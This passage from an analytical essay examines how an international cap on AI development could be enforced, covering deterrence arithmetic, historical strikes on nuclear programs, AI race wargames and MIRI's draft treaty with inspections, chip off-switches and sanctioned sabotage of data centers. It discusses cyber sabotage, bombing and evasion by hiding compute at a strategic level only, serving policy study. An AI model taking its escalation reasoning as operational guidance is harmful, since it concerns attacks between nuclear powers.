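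Leaders might also strike because they wrongly believe that their deterrent is about to fail. Brundage warns that a state in that position could feel an overwhelming need to strike first. Fearon thinks a deliberate nuclear first strike is unlikely and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other is about to attack.

### How a breacher can deter the enforcer

Wildeford and Delaney's main objection to MAIM is that a state can deter sabotage as it would any other attack. They describe a strategy in which the United States would harden its AI projects, keep their progress secret and commit to massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreements.

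Mueller sets out three general ways to prevent attacks on an AI program, and each of them changes a different part of the enforcer's calculation:

- Protecting the program makes an attack less effective, which lowers s.
- Threatening to retaliate makes an attack more dangerous, which raises q.
- Reassuring the rival, or offering it rewards for holding back, makes the breach look less harmful, which lowers D.

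Suppose an attack would avert 80% (s) of a harm of 100 (D), with a 2% chance of starting a war. The enforcer would attack, because it would accept a chance of war of up to 7.5%. Now suppose the breacher protects its data centers, which lowers s to 50%, and promises to share the benefits of its AI, which lowers D to 60. The enforcer would then accept only a 2.5% chance of war, so a threat that raises the chance to 3% would deter the attack.

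Each method has its limits. A country has to pay for protection in advance, and an attacker can choose whichever weak point remains. Promises may not convince a rival that has just watched the breacher break one. Mueller doubts that threatening to retaliate against the attacker's own AI program would be enough, because a state that is losing the race might gladly give up its data centers to destroy the leader's more valuable ones. The breacher would have to threaten something the enforcer values more, which makes escalation more likely.

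Mueller mentions that a state could make its threat to escalate more believable by placing possible targets near civilians. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend the opposite, building large data centers far from cities so that attacks on them would kill fewer people. Remote data centers make a strike less likely to start a war, which makes the threat to enforce a cap more credible. A government considering a breach therefore has a reason to build its data centers in populated areas.

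The breacher's threat to retaliate may be hard to believe too, because retaliating won't restore the data centers an attack has destroyed. If retaliation would bring the breacher a gain of 20 in restored reputation and a direct loss of 5, and a war would bring a loss of 1,000, it would retaliate only if the chance of this leading to war were below 1.5%. An enforcer that understands this might risk an attack despite fierce warnings.

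Mueller thinks such threats are most credible against large attacks, since even a small chance of nuclear retaliation is frightening. An attacker can expect no nuclear response to an attack below some unclear level of severity, and if it thinks it can stay anonymous, threats may not deter it at all. The covert sabotage that a breacher has the most trouble deterring is therefore also the least likely to stop its project. Mueller warns would-be saboteurs that small wars can become big ones, and that they should secretly attack a serious rival only if they are ready for the consequences of exposure.

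### What a breacher loses by obeying

A threat may fail to deter even if everyone believes it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that a state loses its program whether it obeys or is sabotaged. Such a state might as well keep going and hope that the attack fails.

Under a cap, whether a state would carry out such a threat depends on what the cap allows and what the response would destroy. Suppose a breach would gain a state 100, while complying would let it keep permitted AI worth 60 to it.

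| What the response destroys | Breacher's loss compared with complying | Required chance of a response |
|---|---|---|
| Only the forbidden project, on which it has spent 5 | 5 | 95% |
| The forbidden project and all permitted AI | 65 | 61% |

The objection is therefore much weaker when a breacher also risks losing its lawful AI. If the permitted AI were worth 200, the required chance would fall to 33%. In this respect, a generous cap is easier to enforce than a strict one, because a state that is allowed more AI has more to lose by breaching the cap.

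However, the threatened attack has to affect permitted AI, such as the systems that banks and hospitals use. Corrupting one forbidden training run wouldn't do that, and might leave the breacher free to try again. Bombing the data centers that serve those systems would, but it would also look like an attack on the whole economy. Suppose a narrow attack carries a 2% chance of war and a broad one 6%, and each would avert half of a harm of 100. If the enforcer accepts at most a 4.5% chance of war for that benefit, it would carry out only the narrow attack. The breacher would know this and discount the broader threat.

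A chip embargo comes closer to solving the problem, since it holds back both permitted and forbidden AI without killing anyone. It works slowly, but that matters less for a punishment than for an attempt to stop the breach in time. The breaching state could still commandeer its existing chips and build superintelligence, which might be worth more to it than all the permitted AI it had lost.

Mazarr adds that a state that can finish before the attack comes can prevent it. He also believes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The strike model discussed earlier had only several dozen targets, and even hitting that many would be extremely difficult. If Mazarr's count is more accurate, an enforcer that wanted to destroy every target would have to consider nuclear weapons, and few breachers would believe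 a threat to use them.

### A model in which both sides sabotage

Other RAND work suggests that governments may be quite willing to sabotage each other. Philip Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but in the basic game both sides end up choosing sabotage. Payoffs such as these, which are only an illustration, would have that result:

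| | Rival cooperates | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 40 | 10 |
| Sabotage | 50 | 20 |

Sabotage is worth 10 more whatever the rival does, so both sides choose it and get 20 each instead of 40.

This gives some support to the claim that MAIM is the natural state of affairs, but it also makes a cap harder to sustain. In a game like this, each side sabotages its rival whether or not the rival complies, so neither has a reason to stay under the cap. To enforce a cap, a state must be willing to respond to a breach and also to leave a compliant rival alone, and the basic game gives it no reason to do the second.

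Root then adds weapons that could upset the military balance, repeated rounds and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the competition worse. The result for repeated rounds differs from that of Abraham and colleagues, in whose model countries could sometimes sustain restraint by threatening to abandon it for good. The result for preemptive strikes is a warning about the war-risk formula. In the example above, a 1% chance of a war with a loss of 1,000 would cancel the gain from sabotage, as long as cooperating avoided the war. But a government that expects its rival to strike may decide that striking first is safer.

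Cooperation becomes possible in Root's analysis when the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and misaligned AI, but only if both governments take those dangers seriously. If only one does, the other still has no reason to hold back.

### Delaney's estimate

Oscar Delaney, who wrote the critique of MAIM with Wildeford, has also tried to put a number on its chances. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, assumes that the United States is ahead and that China is the one threatening sabotage. He breaks the argument into three claims, each of which assumes that the ones before it are true:

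1. China expects that if the United States alone develops superintelligence, the Communist Party will fall or China will cease to be a great power (70%).
2. China attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months (60%).
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying the three gives about 25%, but the result would be 39% if each figure were ten points higher and 15% if each were ten points lower. Delaney acknowledges that the claims affect one another. China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce American response, and the United States may never race if it expects China to attack and doesn't want to fight.

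The second claim covers both will and ability, since an attack that delayed American AI by only three months wouldn't count. Delaney thinks the strategic case for attacking is strong, but that Chinese leaders may struggle to take such an unfamiliar step. An attack would seem less extreme if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. The war-risk formula supports this, because an attack on a data center adds less risk when a war has already begun.

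An agreed cap might make the third claim more likely. Delaney argues that China would probably have to limit its own AI to get the United States to stop. A cap would already limit both countries' AI, so Washington could describe backing down as returning to an agreement rather than surrendering to a threat. If that raised the third figure to 80%, the total would be 34%. But Washington might think the threat was a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

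Delaney's figures give a 42% chance of an effective Chinese attack, and the United States refuses to back down in two-fifths of those cases, or about 17% overall. A refusal might not lead to war, since the United States could keep building in protected data centers without striking back. But a Chinese government that expected a 40% chance of refusal, and would accept a 7.5% chance of war, would attack only if it thought that fewer than one in five refusals would end in war. For an attack that averted just 30% of the harm, the limit would be about one in sixteen.

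## What governments have done in comparable cases and in simulations

Estimates such as Delaney's rest on little experience, because no government has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival's AI project to hold it back. Several have faced that decision over a rival's nuclear program. The comparison is imperfect, but with nuclear programs too, a government has to act on uncertain evidence, usually against a weapon that doesn't exist yet, and an attack tends to achieve less the longer the government waits.

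| Years | Possible attacker | Target | Target's nuclear weapons | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–64 | United States | China | None | Held back |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | China | A small arsenal | Held back |
| 1981 | Israel | Iraq | None | Attacked |
| 1994 | United States | North Korea | Possibly one or two | Held back |
| 2007 | Israel | Syria | None | Attacked |
| 2025 | Israel, United States | Iran | None | Attacked |

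### When governments held back

President Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would bully its neighbors and take more risks. In July 1963 Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate the test ban, had instructions to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear program or accept American action against it, but Khrushchev showed no interest (William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, 2000).

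The case for an attack then weakened in Washington. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a few Chinese bombs would hardly change the balance of power, since Beijing couldn't use them without inviting a far larger American attack. Even a successful strike would only delay China's program, so an attack seemed to offer little benefit even before counting the risk of war. That September, President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack unprovoked. But they wanted to consider attacking the nuclear sites if the United States went to war with China for another reason, which supports Delaney's view that a war over Taiwan would make an attack on data centers more likely.

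China tested its bomb a month later. The bomb used uranium, but American analysts had expected plutonium, so strikes on the sites they thought most important might not have prevented the test.

When Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in a border river in March 1969, China had nuclear weapons but no missile that could reach Moscow. Soviet leaders worried about how the arsenal would grow and about being drawn into an endless war with a country of 800 million people. In August, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear sites. The Nixon administration signaled that it would be deeply concerned.

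Nobody knows for sure whether the Soviet leaders meant their threat, but it had an effect. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) found that Beijing treated Soviet hints as a bluff until late August, when it learned that Moscow had been sounding out other governments. Within weeks Beijing agreed to talks. But the threat also caused a false alarm that Moscow can't have wanted. In October, China's leaders suspected that the arrival of Soviet negotiators was cover for a surprise attack, so they left Beijing and put their nuclear forces on alert.

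In the spring of 1994 North Korea began removing fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. The rods held enough plutonium for about five or six bombs. The Pentagon planned a strike with cruise missiles and stealth aircraft, and Defense Secretary William Perry was confident that it would destroy the site. The main argument against it was the risk of war. North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, and American commanders estimated that a war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in its first 90 days.

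Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June 1994 and brought back the outline of a deal. The deal froze plutonium production for about eight years, longer than most estimates of how long a strike delays a nuclear program, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The threat of attack may have helped the negotiations. The episode also shows that a state doesn't need nuclear weapons to make an attack on its program too dangerous.

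### When governments attacked

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, on June 7, 1981, because Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed it would produce plutonium for bombs. Iraq was fighting Iran and could hardly open a second front, so Israel expected mainly diplomatic consequences. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid, and the United States briefly delayed deliveries of fighter jets.

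The raid destroyed the reactor, but it may have made Iraq's nuclear program more dangerous. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), drawing on Iraqi sources, that the program had been drifting before the attack and that Saddam Hussein then gave it a clear aim, money and secrecy. Dan Reiter noted in a 2005 article on the raid that the program grew from about 400 scientists and technicians to 7,000 after the attack. Iraq moved from a French-built reactor, which inspectors and French engineers could visit, to working on uranium enrichment at secret sites.

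The 1991 Gulf War showed how much of its nuclear program Iraq had hidden after Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor. According to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), American planners began the air campaign with two nuclear targets on their list, and inspectors later found more than 20 sites. Defenders of the raid reply that Saddam might have wanted a bomb anyway, and that he still had none in 1991. Both could be true. If so, the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb but left other governments unable to tell for how long.

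Syria's case went better for the attacker. In 2007 Israel told Washington that Syria was secretly building a reactor with North Korean help. President George W. Bush declined to bomb it because American intelligence agencies were sure it was a reactor but had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons program. Israel destroyed it that September and said nothing publicly. Israeli officials had expected that boasting would force President Bashar al-Assad to respond, while silence would let him pretend nothing had happened. He did so, and Syria cleared the site and isn't known to have rebuilt the reactor.

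Israel's silence didn't weaken the message, since Assad knew who had attacked him and why, much as a breacher would if an enforcer admitted sabotage only in private. But Syria had one reactor, little ability to build another and no good way to hurt Israel, whereas China and the United States have dozens of data centers and plenty of ways to hurt each other.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and American bombers joined on June 22 with bombs designed to reach underground facilities. The attackers had reason to expect less retaliation than in earlier years, since Israel had weakened Iran's air defenses and Iran's ally Hezbollah. Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities, but it answered the American strike with an attack on a base in Qatar that it had warned about.

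Estimates of the damage varied as much as they had for Stuxnet. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. Outsiders couldn't check either estimate because inspections had halted. Iran's response in 2025 was mild, but when the United States and Israel went to war with it again eight months later, partly over its nuclear program, Iran answered with the attacks across the Gulf that damaged Amazon's data centers. An enforcer that has to keep attacking should therefore expect the risk of a wider war to change from one attack to the next.

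### What makes a government consider an attack

Six well-known cases can't show what usually leads a government to attack. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, uses statistics to study the question. It covers every instance they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which one country attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons, and compares those pairs of countries with pairs in which neither considered it.

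Three conditions made an attack, or serious thought of one, more likely:

- The two countries had fought each other before.
- The country with the nuclear program was highly autocratic.
- Their foreign policy interests were far apart.

The United States would have found all three in China, since the two countries had fought in Korea. But the study counts considering an attack as well as carrying one out, and in 1964 Washington considered attacking and decided against it. The results are therefore better evidence of when governments are tempted to attack than of when they actually do, which is what matters for the credibility of a threat.

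### Nuclear-armed rivals

Israel and the United States attacked states that had no nuclear weapons and, at the time, limited ability to retaliate. No nuclear-armed state has openly bombed another's nuclear program to slow it. India considered attacking Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s, but in 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They exchange lists of those facilities every January.

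Nuclear weapons don't rule out every strike on a rival's territory. In May 2025 India and Pakistan hit each other's air bases with missiles and drones for several days. Nuclear weapons have also done little to prevent secret sabotage. The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that President Obama had ordered the Pentagon to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile tests, years after the country's first nuclear test. Many of the missiles failed, although outsiders couldn't tell how many failures were caused by sabotage, and North Korea successfully tested an intercontinental-range missile in July 2017.

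This record matches the lower rungs of the MAIM escalation ladder much better than the upper ones. Nuclear-armed states sabotage each other's weapons programs but have not bombed them, and the sabotage doesn't seem to stop the programs.

That pattern should be applied to AI with caution, for two reasons. First, destroying a data center, unlike destroying nuclear weapons, doesn't directly threaten a rival's ability to retaliate, so the rival's leader might feel less pressure to respond with everything available. Second, and more importantly, Washington held back in 1964 partly because it judged that it could tolerate a Chinese bomb. A government convinced that its rival was about to gain permanent dominance would weigh the decision differently, and the nuclear record has no example of a state that believed this, had the means to attack a nuclear-armed rival, and chose not to.

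### Burdette and Demelash on the race to AGI

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash examined whether states might go to war over AGI. They set out a framework of variables that shape the pressure for preventive war and applied it to three scenarios. They judged war unlikely in absolute terms, but found that a state would be relatively more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

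That second finding is less surprising given who would be attacking. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to attack a leader that is strong and getting stronger. A state that already has AGI may be able to attack more effectively and defend itself better. Suppose AGI raises the share of harm an attack averts from 30% to 80% and cuts the loss from a war from 1,000 to 500. If the harm is 100 and the direct costs are 5, the highest acceptable chance of war rises from 2.5% to 15%.

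This weakens the case for matching breakout, which otherwise looks like the least warlike response to a breach. If the breacher finishes first, it has a reason to attack the enforcer's project before the enforcer catches up.

According to Clark's (2025) summary in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430*, the paper concludes that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers, because keeping leaders ignorant of what AI might do seems indefensible, but leaders who understand it may be more willing to attack. The same dilemma applies to enforcing a cap. Officials won't risk much to stop a recursion unless they believe it leads to superintelligence, but that belief also makes them more dangerous if the alarm is false.

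According to a RAND analysis summarized in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about what AGI will bring might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. In 1964, doubt about how much the Chinese bomb mattered favored waiting. It isn't obvious that doubt about AGI would do the same, because leaders in 1964 could expect to deter China after it had the bomb.

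### The proposal to consider bombing Chinese data centers

In September 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) presented attacking a rival's AI program as a plan to flatten the Chinese competition. The official was Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration and is now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The story draws on *Superpowers and AGI*, the report he published there on August 27, and on an online event on September 3.

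As preparation, Stokes wanted the government to consider whether diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military measures, including preemptive strikes on data centers, could keep China from reaching AGI first. He also wanted agencies such as the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such steps. Besides the exercise on intervening against Chinese AGI, the summary of the CNAS report recommends diplomatic channels to China and preparations to steal or reverse engineer the technology, but it doesn't mention bombing.

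Stokes called military strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, a French account. Wilkins reports that Stokes thought cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, objected that attacking data centers over what they might be used for in future would be reckless and could start a war between two nuclear powers.

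The proposal assumes a situation that didn't exist in 2026, when the United States was ahead and China would have needed a surprise breakthrough to reach AGI first. It is also in tension with another of the report's conclusions, that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance and that turning it into power might sometimes be unworkable. If that is right, an attack would prevent less harm and so justify less risk of war.

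The remarks are weak evidence of American will, because Stokes speaks for a think tank and the government has adopted no such policy. Chinese planners can still learn from them that people close to American policymaking regard bombing as an option to study, which might slightly raise the planners' estimate of the chance of a response. The remarks also give them a reason to disperse and hide their data centers years before any cap exists.

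### Intelligence Rising

Simpler versions of the exercises Stokes wants have existed for years. The best documented is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew lessons from 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The games took place before MAIM was proposed, so the players weren't testing that idea.

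Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two of them governments (usually the United States and China) and two of them technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) puts the length of a game at four to five hours. In each turn:

1. Every team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to divide its AI research. It can keep either choice secret.
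2. The facilitator resolves all the moves at once, using judgment, dice and scores for each team's money and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power.
3. A team that reaches the most advanced AI rolls dice to find out whether its system is safe. If any team's system is unsafe, the story ends badly.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in "quite a few games" the team or alliance in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. A typical attack was a joint cyber operation by China and Tencent against Alphabet's research. Players used cyberattacks widely from early on, mostly for spying and theft, but military force rarely mattered before the end. Earlier military action usually involved Taiwan, and cutting off chips slowed AI progress without stopping it. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games.

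In a few of the games, teams agreed to something close to a capability cap, either by slowing down or by developing the AI jointly. The facilitator then secretly asked each party whether it would comply. The more effort the teams had put into verification, the harder it was to cheat. Usually at least one team with a lot of AI research capacity defected. Agreements made hastily near the end often collapsed into cyber or military conflict in the closing minutes.

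Players didn't always retaliate, however. When a theft of AI secrets on the last turn suddenly changed who was ahead, the other side sometimes escalated, sometimes negotiated and sometimes did nothing. Fighting never improved the outcome. It destroyed data centers and safety research, and gave the survivors a reason to deploy their AI in a hurry. Any response that leaves a breacher partly intact risks the same rush, since a damaged project that expects another attack may cut safety work first.

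In the games, building up military power seemed less destabilizing than building up cyber power, perhaps because teams built up military power in public and cyber power in secret. This fits the earlier point about secret cyberweapons. In the 2024 preprint, Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that running the games greatly increased their concern about a direct military conflict over AI.

The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises when it wrote *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional account of a race between an American and a Chinese company. In the story, China steals the American company's model, and the US government responds with cyberattacks. These do little damage because China has already moved much of its computing power to an isolated, heavily guarded site. American officials then draw up plans to bomb data centers as a last resort. *Against racing to AGI* warns about this same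 sequence of theft, failed sabotage and talk of missiles. But the story follows a single path chosen by its writers, so it doesn't show how often players in the exercises took that path.

### How far a game can show will

Players who attack in a game have nothing real to lose. In the earlier war-risk example, a government accepts at most a 7.5% chance of war in exchange for the more effective response. A player who counts the loss from war as 100 instead of 1,000 would accept 75%. Attacks in Intelligence Rising also cluster on the last turn, when players won't have to live in the world that follows.

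According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, wargames usually have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, and they give players a strong bias toward action that real leaders don't share. Intelligence Rising has the further problem that its facilitators also designed the game, judged the moves and wrote the paper. They filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games, and "quite a few" is their impression rather than a count. Many players worked on AI or were training to, and accumulating power was one way for a state to win.

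Still, simulations aren't always biased toward force. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly examined 26 wargames played by American policymakers during the Cold War and found that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none. Experienced officials managing an imaginary crisis may behave differently from people trying to win a race. Pauly's players resemble the people who would decide on a strike more closely, and their caution matches what governments did in 1964, 1969 and 1994.

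Games are better suited to testing whether players notice a red line or misread a signal, because that depends less on what they have to lose. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises RAND has run that are more suitable for this. Participants face an acute crisis on the way to transformative AI, and a simulated National Security Advisor helps them work out what the crisis means. An enforcer could use the same format to find out how long its officials take to agree that a breach has happened. To test whether its threat would deter, it would also need the breacher to be played by people who don't know what the enforcer meant by its warnings.

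## Making responses more believable and less dangerous

Proposals for strengthening the threat behind a cap are meant to make a response more likely, faster or less burdensome for the enforcer. The table shows the main effect of each.

| Device | Main effect on the response |
|---|---|
| Responses announced in advance | More likely, because inaction would damage the enforcer's reputation |
| Data centers away from cities | Cheaper, because a strike would kill fewer people |
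| Agreed inspections | Faster, because evidence arrives sooner |
| Joint off-switches | Faster, and less likely to start a war |
| Penalties that take effect unless stopped | More likely and faster, because nobody has to approve them |
| Earlier red lines | More time to respond |
| Responses authorized by treaty | Cheaper, because fewer governments object |

### Announcing the response in advance

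A government can bind itself by announcing how it will respond to each kind of breach. In the two-step game, responding to a breach averts a harm of 80 but causes the enforcer a loss of 120, so it would normally let the breach pass. If its leaders would lose more than 40 in trust and votes by breaking a public promise, they do better to respond. Political scientists call this loss an audience cost.

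Audience costs don't always force a government to act. In August 2012 President Obama said that using chemical weapons in Syria would cross a red line. A year later a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Obama prepared strikes and asked Congress to approve them, then accepted a Russian plan under which Syria gave up its declared stockpile. The threat helped produce that deal, but critics said the decision not to strike gave rivals reason to doubt American red lines. If an AI breach were ambiguous, a hesitant government could avoid acting more easily, because it could deny that a breach had happened.

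Hendrycks and Khoja point out that mild first steps can also justify harsher ones later. If a state ignores the early steps, refuses to talk and fortifies its project, its rivals can be much surer that it means harm.

But a published ladder also lets a breacher work out in advance whether a breach is worthwhile. A breacher that expects to gain 30 from a small breach and lose 10 on the lowest rungs can take the gain and stop before the responses get harsher. Climbing the ladder also takes time. If the enforcer waits three weeks to see whether each response has worked, it reaches the fifth rung after 12 weeks. The enforcer can reduce both problems by reserving the right to skip rungs, though that makes the ladder less predictable.

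### Choosing where data centers go

If building data centers far from cities lowers the chance that a strike starts a war from 9% to 5%, an enforcer that would accept a risk of up to 7.5% becomes willing to attack. Since a potential breacher has reason to prefer a city, a cap could require data centers to be built in remote places. Satellites can check compliance years before any breach, but the rule would not affect data centers already near cities.

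### Inspections within a week

MIRI has produced the most detailed plan for inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead it as the first members of its Executive Council.

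Under the draft, a worried government first questions the suspected state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to explain itself. If the explanation isn't good enough, the council can order a challenge inspection, and the suspected state must open the site within 24 hours. Inspectors could therefore arrive about a week after the first question. The draft allows 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, nearly three times as many as the United States wanted in the 1963 test-ban talks.

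An inspection can make an enforcer more willing to act against a real breacher and less likely to attack an innocent state. In the earlier example, about 30% of flagged projects were breaches. If inspectors recognize 90% of breaches and wrongly accuse 5% of innocent projects, 88% of the flagged projects that fail inspection are breaches, compared with about 4% of those that pass.

However, the council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and the two most likely suspects both sit on it. The United States could block an inspection in Texas, and China could block one in Inner Mongolia. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead proposes a council of 15 that would approve inspections by majority vote. That would stop a suspect from protecting itself with a single vote, but it might also stop the superpowers from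 signing.

Scher and colleagues offer two partial remedies. The treaty's technical body would share everything it learned with both Washington and Beijing, so that each could reach its own judgment. Members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which might matter a lot because people working on secret recursive self-improvement may fear it themselves.

### Joint off-switches

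The same paper mentions stronger devices that the draft leaves out. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's large chip clusters, so that either government could permanently disable the other's AI hardware. Alternatively, factories could build locks into all new chips, which would run only while several governments kept renewing their licenses. A third option is to put important data centers in other countries, which could seize them if the owner left the treaty. (Barnett and Scher use "Off Switch" more broadly, for all the technology, laws and institutions needed to halt dangerous AI.)

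A switch could stop a recursion in seconds without a missile strike. It would also resemble nuclear deterrence more closely than MAIM does, because a side whose chips were disabled could still disable the attacker's, provided it didn't need its own AI chips to send the signal. Neither side would then gain much by using its switch first. But an enforcer responding to a real breach would have to expect to lose its own AI services too, which might include systems its banks and hospitals rely on.

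The owner of a cluster might also find a way to block the switch, or a hacker might learn to trigger it. If there is a 2% chance each year that somebody uses it by mistake or in an unrelated dispute, the chance of at least one such use over a decade is about 18%. Governments may therefore insist on a switch that turns chips off only temporarily.

Licenses have a different gap, because they wouldn't cover chips already in use. At the growth rate used earlier, those older chips would make up one-eighth of the total after 21 months. Until then, a breacher could run much of its project on them.

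### Penalties that nobody has to approve

A chip that stops working when its license expires imposes a penalty without anyone having to make a new decision. The snapback clause in the Iran nuclear deal worked similarly, restoring sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

Changing the default can make a penalty much more likely to take effect. Suppose five governments must all approve a penalty, and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so. The penalty takes effect only 33% of the time. If it instead takes effect unless all five agree to stop it, it goes ahead 97% of the time, even if each has a 50% chance of wanting to stop it.

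A penalty triggered by a false alarm would also go ahead 97% of the time. Automation therefore suits measures that governments can reverse, such as suspending chip sales, much better than it suits missile strikes. Automatic penalties also don't guarantee compliance, as Iran showed. But an expired chip would stop working without anyone's help, unlike the UN sanctions, which Russia and China could obstruct.

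### Red lines at chips and data centers

MIRI proposed moving the red line back to chip production or large concentrations of computing power. The draft treaty applies this idea by banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.

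At the rate used earlier, 16 H100s would need almost five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, while a hidden cluster of 1,000 would need about a month. The limit on clusters therefore gives an enforcer plenty of warning about small violations but not about large hidden ones.

Better algorithms would shrink that margin. The draft cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years, which is below the ban's threshold. The draft therefore also forbids research that would make AI training much more efficient. Such research is far harder to see than a data center. To enforce this rule, the treaty would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and auditors inside high-risk organizations.

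A stricter cap could lengthen breakout time by requiring the destruction of existing chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues think a breacher might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but they doubt this is worth giving up all the safe uses of AI chips.

An earlier red line also makes enforcers less willing to respond forcefully, because most violations would be far from superintelligence. Suppose only one oversized cluster in 20 would lead to a harm of 1,000, so the expected harm is 50. Using the earlier formula, an enforcer that could avert 80% of the expected harm would accept only a 3.5% chance of war, compared with 79.5% if the full harm were certain. Threatening to bomb a country over its seventeenth chip would be absurd, but threatening to demand an inspection might work.

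### What the draft treaty lets states do

If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator surrender AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. The rules for these are the center of the enforcement scheme:

1. A party needs credible evidence that someone is doing forbidden work aimed at superintelligence, or is about to.
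2. Except in an emergency, it first tries milder measures, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.
3. It may then sabotage, seize or destroy the AI hardware involved, in proportion to the threat and with as little harm to civilians as practical.
4. It publishes a statement, once security permits, that names its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.
5. It stops once the coalition confirms that the dangerous work has ended, or once the other side has verifiably given up its chips.
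6. The council reviews the attack afterward and can penalize the attacker if it was unnecessary or disproportionate.

Members promise not to treat an attack that follows these rules as aggression or to retaliate against it. A state that wants to leave the treaty must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Even after leaving, it would face attack if it worked on superintelligence.

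These clauses would probably make responding less damaging to the attacker, because other members would have less reason to impose sanctions on it. The promise not to retaliate offers less protection against the breacher, which has already broken the treaty's main promise. Abecassis compares the arrangement to a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against a common threat. The comparison fits best when a smaller country breaks the cap and Washington and Beijing act together, and least well when one of those two is the breacher.

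In that case, a government needs the council's consensus to inspect a suspicious site, but it can decide on its own that it has enough evidence to attack. If Beijing blocked an inspection, Washington would have no lawful way under the treaty to get inside the building, but it could still claim a right to bomb it. A better draft would make it easier to inspect a site than to destroy it.

### Would the UN Charter allow it?

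Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans states from using or threatening force against other states. *Attacking Big Data*, an article from the US Military Academy's Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war, lists three exceptions: consent by the affected state, authorization by the Security Council, and self-defense against an actual or imminent attack.

The draft treaty relies mainly on self-defense, citing Article 51 of the UN Charter and stating that the speed and scale of the danger may require pre-emptive action. This goes well beyond the usual rule, because training an AI isn't an armed attack, even if the model might later make one possible. Grimal and Pollard (2023) argue that AI could allow states to treat some action against threats that aren't yet imminent as "anticipatory" self-defense, but they call their own position "highly provocative."

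The veto rules out Security Council authorization for an attack on the United States or China. Consent looks more promising, since every member would have agreed to the rules in advance. But a government about to be bombed will presumably say it no longer consents, and the Charter takes precedence over any conflicting treaty.

Cyprus shows how such a clause can go wrong. A 1960 treaty gave Britain, Greece and Turkey each a right to take action to restore the island's agreed constitutional order. Turkey invoked this right when it invaded after a coup in 1974, and Turkish troops are still there. Lawyers still dispute whether the clause allowed force. The MIRI draft bans regime change and permanent occupation to try to prevent a similar outcome, but the ban on occupation depends on other members' willingness to make the attacker leave.

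The draft would also allow attacks on states that never joined the treaty. Its legal case is weakest against these states because they haven't consented.

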